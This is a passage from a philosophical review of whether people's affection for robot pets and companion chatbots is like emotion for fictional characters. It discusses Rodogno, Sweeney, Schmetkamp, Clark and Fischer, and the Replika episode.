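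Life with a dog can be like this. The owner gets up early, knows the neighbours through their dogs, plans holidays around the animal and will probably outlive it. A robot dog appeals to some buyers because it removes most of these demands. It can still break down, and its maker can stop repairing it, so the owner does not have complete control. Some people may build their days around a robot, and Russell's account allows for that, but an owner has to change less to live with a more convenient companion.

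The loss could also affect people who never buy a robot. Pugmire argues that society shapes our emotional lives as much as personality does, and that a given kind of society may make only certain emotions possible. If few families kept animals, many children would have little chance to learn what it is like to care for a creature with demands of its own.

How much this should worry us depends on what the robots replace. Some of the people UnHerd quotes could presumably keep a dog, and for them a robot would replace the life they might have had with a real animal. Inger has no such choice if she cannot keep an animal and has few visitors. Midgley observes that a dog often helps a lonely person back into human company, and that "people must love whom they can". A robot might do the same for Inger if a carer used it to bring residents together.

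But a care home may have few visitors because nobody has arranged any. If Paro keeps the residents content, the staff and families will feel less pressure to arrange visits. A robot that at first only made up for a lack of company could then help to prolong it.

Rodogno also allows that robots might create new ways of living. Li and Xu (2026) write in *Reflecting, Evoking, and Reshaping Connection* that he draws on Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology who treats the introduction of new technology as a social experiment. Rodogno suggests that social robots could make society "a training ground" where people try out new types of attachment. Opting out of such an experiment would be hard, because people who avoided robots would still live among those who used them.

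Li and Xu's own study gives a small sample of what people might learn. They lent 20 people aged 18 to 25, some of them students, a desktop robot called Eilik for a week. It is about five inches tall, trembles when someone lifts it, and may calm down when they touch its head. In diaries and interviews, the participants associated human companionship with shared experiences, support, mutual investment and unpredictability. They valued the robot more for its practical benefits, and it also gave them an outlet for their emotions.

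These participants could still tell the two kinds of companionship apart, which is mildly reassuring, but they had formed their idea of companionship long before they used Eilik. Rodogno's worry is more pressing for children who grow up with robot companions, and lending a robot to young adults for a week cannot show what those children would come to expect from a friend or a pet.

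## Later accounts of robots and chatbots as fictions

By March 2026, the citation registry Crossref had counted 30 works citing Rodogno's article. Some engage with his argument, as Kusano and Mizukami do when they test and extend the comparison with fiction, while others mention him only in passing. Sweeney (2021), in *A fictional dualism model of social robots*, cites him approvingly in two footnotes but does not discuss his argument in her main text. Schmetkamp (2020), in *Understanding A.I.*, and Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, also compare robots with fictions but do not cite him. Their similar ideas are therefore not evidence of his influence, though they suggest that the comparison occurs readily to people who think about robots.

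### Sweeney's fictional dualism

Rodogno asks whether the owner of a robot pet is making a mistake. Paula Sweeney, a philosopher at the University of Aberdeen, asks whether the owner's feelings are a reason to give the robot rights.

She begins with cases in which people felt for a machine. Kate Darling and Hannes Gassert ran a workshop in Geneva where groups played with Pleos, robot dinosaurs about the size of small cats. The organisers then asked them to tie up, hit and "kill" the robots. Many participants refused, and some shielded the robots from other members of their group. One woman took out her Pleo's battery and later sheepishly admitted that she had wanted to "spare it the pain". In the end the organisers could persuade the groups to sacrifice only one. The US military tested an insect-like robot that lost a leg whenever it set off a landmine and kept going on the rest. The colonel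 in charge stopped the test because he could not bear to watch the burned machine drag itself on its last leg.

Darling thinks such reactions give us reason to consider legal protection for social robots. Joanna Bryson instead concludes that designers should avoid giving robots human-like features. Sweeney wants to keep the attachment that makes robots like Paro useful, but she doesn't think it should settle any moral question. She argues that the colonel might feel the same about the robot as about a dog trained to sniff out mines, but need not conclude that they are similar kinds of thing.

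She explains his feeling with a model she calls fictional dualism. In this model, a social robot is a mechanical object with a "fictional overlay", a character with needs and feelings that the user creates and projects onto it. Readers of a novel create little of the character, because the author has already described it, while a child with a teddy bear creates nearly all of it. A robot falls in between. Paro's makers gave it soft fur and a plaintive cry, and Inger, our care-home resident, imagines the sadness behind the cry.

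Sweeney then points out that films can make an audience cry, yet hardly anyone wants a law to stop screenwriters harming their characters. If our empathy for a robot is empathy for a fictional character, it gives us no more reason to protect the robot than we have to protect a character in a film. She also thinks that rights would make Paro useless. People who cannot look after a living thing can look after Paro, and if it had an animal's rights, someone would have to check that nobody was abusing it.

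Sweeney acknowledges that teenagers who pull the limbs off a robot break something real, whereas no real leg bleeds when a villain stabs James Bond in the leg. But she replies that people dislike seeing most things destroyed, even the windows of a house due for demolition. Disgust alone is a poor reason for a ban, since liberal societies allow plenty of behaviour that many people find repulsive, such as talking with a mouth full of food.

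Sweeney's comparison with fiction supports a narrower claim than her conclusion about robot rights, namely that our emotions are no direct sign that a robot deserves moral consideration. In a footnote, she wonders whether people also invent inner lives for animals. Suppose a girl imagines that her gerbil is planning an escape. The plan is a fiction, but the gerbil will still suffer if she forgets to feed it. So a fictional overlay does not rule out a real mind, and the case against robot rights has to rest on what robots are like. Sweeney accepts this, saying that what goes on inside a robot still matters and that future technology might change the answer.

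Sweeney also writes that people engaging with a social robot can easily stop seeing it for what it is, and that separating the object from the character then takes some effort. This is awkward for Rodogno, because an owner who never made that effort would be close to misrepresenting the robot. Sweeney answers that we can "toggle" between the two views, and she denies that the attachment is irrational or overly sentimental. In her later book, *Social Robots* (2023), she presents it as a natural and life-enhancing continuation of our relationship to fiction.

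### Schmetkamp's case for moral consideration

Susanne Schmetkamp, a philosopher at the University of Fribourg, starts from much the same comparison but is more favourable to robots. By empathy she means grasping another's mental states and in some way re-experiencing them. This does not require caring about the other, and a sadist needs it too. She first asks how anyone could empathise with a robot, since it has no conscious states to grasp.

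Fictional characters have none either, and Schmetkamp thinks we empathise with them by taking up their perspective on their world. A robot has a perspective in a weaker sense, because it registers its surroundings, sorts and evaluates them, and acts on the result. Unlike Anna Karenina, it can also answer back. Schmetkamp imagines a care robot that objects when a patient refuses to take medicine.

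Schmetkamp then considers why we should empathise with robots. Empathy might help us predict what they will do, but valuing it for that reason treats them only as tools. Another argument is the Kantian one Sparrow avoided, that callousness towards robots could spread to people. She doubts this is well supported and thinks it confuses empathy with compassion. Her own reason is that we increasingly share our surroundings and activities with robots. How we treat them is part of how we understand ourselves, and she thinks that as members of democratic societies we should take them seriously as social companions.

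This is a reason to think about our own conduct, but it is less clear that it gives robots a claim on us. Schmetkamp contrasts using robots as instruments with taking them seriously "for their own sake". If a robot has no experiences, however, it is hard to see what could be good or bad for it. A carer who throws Paro into a cupboard in front of Inger may show contempt for her, and Inger could reasonably object, but the seal is no worse off. Schmetkamp leaves robots' moral status open, so she and Sweeney could agree that Paro has no rights and still disagree about whether empathy for robots is a good basis for living with them.

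### Clark and Fischer's depictions

Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford, and Kerstin Fischer, who studies human-robot interaction at the University of Southern Denmark, want to explain how people can treat a robot as a companion while knowing that it is a machine. They propose that people see social robots as depictions of social agents, in the way that a ventriloquist's dummy depicts a cheeky boy. Someone who looks at such a depiction can attend to three things:

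- the base, which in Paro's case is the motors, sensors and fur;
- the depiction proper, meaning those features of the object that count as portraying something, such as the seal's eyes but not its charging socket;
- the scene depicted, in which a baby seal lies in someone's lap and cries.

People can move quickly between treating a robot as a person and treating it as a machine. In one recording, an English-speaking robot called Smooth brings water to three Danish adults. When it says "Cheers!", a woman raises her glass and says "Cheers" back, although the robot has no arms and cannot drink. She then speaks Danish to her companions, which would be very rude in front of a real English-speaking guest.

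Clark and Fischer also point out that not everyone plays along with a robot's social behaviour. In one study, 97 per cent of participants returned a robot's greeting when it offered to shake hands. In the lobby of a Danish concert hall, 78 per cent of people did so, and only 40 per cent replied to a robotic wheelchair in a laboratory. This is evidence against the view that people respond to such machines automatically. It is weaker evidence about feelings such as pity, because people often cannot choose to withhold them as they can a greeting.

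Clark and Fischer's view of emotion is close to Rodogno's. Owners of the robot dog AIBO wrote on an online forum that they cared about it as a pal or thought of it as family, yet 75 per cent of the postings used words like "battery", "toy" or "computer". Clark and Fischer conclude that the owners distinguished the machine from the dog it depicted, and that their feelings were for the dog. If so, the owners had the accurate view that Rodogno's defence requires. The figure is better evidence than Sparrow offered for the opposite view, but it does not quite prove the point, since a person can mention a battery and still half believe that the dog misses them.

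The account also bears on who is to blame when things go wrong. Clark and Fischer compare a robot to a server in a bakery. If the server cheats a customer, the bakery is legally responsible. Every robot likewise has people behind it who designed, made or own it, but they are harder to identify than a puppeteer.

Several of the researchers who replied to Clark and Fischer think that people take robots more seriously than this. Eng, Chi and Gray (2023) argue in *People treat social robots as real social agents* that when people meet a machine that moves and talks, they interact with it as an authentic agent with a mind. Clark and Fischer (2023) reply in *On depicting social agents* that calling something "seen as" a real agent implies that it isn't one. This reply is weak because Eng and colleagues were describing how people respond, and people can respond to a robot as an agent whether or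 not it is one.

Malle and Zhao (2023) distinguish the claim that robots are depictions from the claim that people conceive of them as depictions. Clark and Fischer conflate the two. Rodogno's defence depends on something like the second claim. Paro depicts a seal whatever anyone thinks, but a resident who takes it for a living animal is not responding to it as a depiction.

### Feelings that lead to action

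Blatter and Weber-Guskar raise a more specific objection in *Fictional emotions and emotional reactions to social robots* (2023). Emotions normally dispose us to act. Fear, for example, makes us want to get away, and compassion makes us want to comfort someone. Fiction weakens this effect, as when theatregoers leave Tybalt alone. If feelings for robots were of the same kind, their effect on action should be similarly weak.

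Clark and Fischer thought people would respond less urgently to harm to a robot than to harm to a person. They imagined a woman, Amy, who sees a forklift truck injure a man and rushes to help him. If the truck hit the humanoid robot Asimo instead, they wrote, she would take her time and tell the owner about the damage. Blatter and Weber-Guskar replied that this is only a guess about what Amy would do, and that real people have done much more for robots. Soldiers have risked their lives to save robots they worked with, and have held a funeral for one that cleared mines.

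They offer two ways to keep the depiction theory. First, people may separate the machine from the character in their thinking but not in their feelings, especially when the robot is in the room with them. Some studies have found that people feel more empathy for a physically present robot than for a simulated one. This explanation is close to the one based on aliefs, since both say that people respond in ways that don't follow their accurate beliefs. Second, a robot's parts may depict parts of a body, and seeing these damaged can upset us even if we don't imagine anyone being hurt. That would fit the colonel, who could have been upset at watching an insect-like machine lose its legs without imagining that it had a mind. It is less helpful in explaining why a soldier would run into danger to fetch a robot.

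In their response, Clark and Fischer say that fiction can also make people act. Clark admits that he sometimes shouts "Watch out!" at characters in crime films on television. But shouting at a television takes little effort. The soldiers' behavior is much harder to explain as a response to fiction, unless they also had practical reasons to save a machine that protected their unit.

These cases matter to Rodogno's view because, as Kusano reads him, he thinks our feelings for fictions are disconnected from our other beliefs. A soldier who risks his life out of pity for a robot has let that feeling influence a very serious decision. He may still believe, correctly, that the robot feels nothing, but he can no longer defend himself by comparing his pity to weeping at a play, because people who weep at plays don't try to rescue the characters. Inger does much less out of affection, and stroking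 a robot seal would be reasonable even if she felt nothing for it.

### Chatbots and the Replika case

Fictionalism is the view that treating a robot or chatbot as having a mind is a form of make-believe. Some philosophers who defend it for chatbots consider much of Rodogno's analysis compatible with their own. A chatbot has no fur or face, so they look for the make-believe in what users do. Someone who says "you're welcome" to a supermarket checkout can be pretending without thinking "I shall now pretend that this machine thanked me". A bereaved woman who uses a chatbot that imitates a dead friend knows that the friend has died. She pretends by telling it her news and asking its advice, though she may never think of this as pretending.

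This makes fictionalism easier to apply, because it no longer requires the conscious understanding that Kusano thought users might lack. It also makes the view harder to test, because a woman who believed that her friend was still alive might type the same messages. To tell her apart from someone engaging with a fiction, we would have to look at what she does elsewhere, such as whether she helps to clear her friend's flat.

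Fictionalists also suggest that people become more attached to a chatbot the more they imagine it having a life between conversations, just as viewers of *Mary Poppins* imagine that she goes on existing between her scenes. Software encourages this when it works unattended and comes back with something new, or when its replies reflect past exchanges with the user. In this respect a chatbot is like a video game in which a character the player has betrayed behaves differently when they meet again. It is less like a novel, which stays the same whoever reads it.

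Users of the companion chatbot Replika showed in 2023 how strong the attachment can be. The company disabled the chatbot's erotic features amid concern about children's exposure to them, and many users found that their companions had become cold overnight. One wrote of crying after a last loving conversation. Another said it was like being in love with someone who then "got a damn lobotomy". The company later let existing users return to the earlier version. One of them, a married man who had named his chatbot Lily Rose, said the relationship was as real as the one with his wife, and worried that a new model would make Lily Rose obsolete.

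Grief at this loss doesn't show that these users had false beliefs. They had lost something real, a conversation they looked forward to every day, and a person can grieve for that without thinking that a mind has gone. Viewers are also sad when a series they love ends, but they lose only the chance to watch. Replika's users had been talking about their own lives to a character that answered. The man's remark about his wife is also ambiguous. If he meant that his feelings were just as strong, Rodogno can defend him, but if he meant that Lily Rose cared about him as his wife does, he was misrepresenting the chatbot.

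Some people do come to believe sincerely that a chatbot is conscious. Blake Lemoine, then an engineer at Google, reached that conclusion about the company's language model LaMDA after long conversations with it about religion, emotions and dread. Fictionalism does not describe him, because he was not engaged in make-believe. The musician Holly Herndon is a better example for fictionalists. She made an album with Spawn, a neural network she helped create, and described it as a member of her ensemble and an "artificial intelligence baby", but she added that "there's no consciousness yet".

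The Replika case also shows a weakness in the comparison with novels. A company can change a chatbot companion at any time, whereas Tolstoy could not rewrite the copies of Anna Karenina that readers already owned. Even users who never forget that the chatbot is a fiction therefore depend on the company that runs it. For this reason, some fictionalists suggest that companies may owe a special duty of care to users who rely on these chatbots, particularly those who are isolated or recently bereaved.

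### Rodogno's other work on robots

Rodogno returned to the subject with Johanna Seibt, a philosopher at Aarhus University, in *Understanding Emotions and Their Significance through Social Robots, and Vice Versa* (Seibt and Rodogno 2019). They wrote it for a special issue of the journal *Techné* on social robots, emotions and social cognition. Aarhus University's call for papers for the issue highlighted the robots' ability to elicit attachment.

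Seibt has since objected to Clark and Fischer's assumption that people experience social robots "always and only" as depictions. Rodogno's 2016 argument is compatible with that objection. He needs to show that affection for a robot can work like affection for a fictional character. This may be true of Inger most of the time, even if other people, or Inger herself on a bad day, experience the robot differently.

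The moral status of robots is a separate question. Rodogno's chapter "Robots and the Limits of Morality" appeared in Marco Nørskov's collection *Social Robots: Boundaries, Potential, Challenges* in 2016, the same year as the print version of his article. The article starts from the premise that robot pets do not, on the face of it, seem to deserve the affection they receive. That premise is safe for Paro and AIBO, but the defence of their owners depends on it. If someone built a robot seal that could suffer, an owner who treated its cry as part of a story would be misrepresenting it, and she might find it convenient to believe the suffering was fictional when she wanted to switch the robot off.
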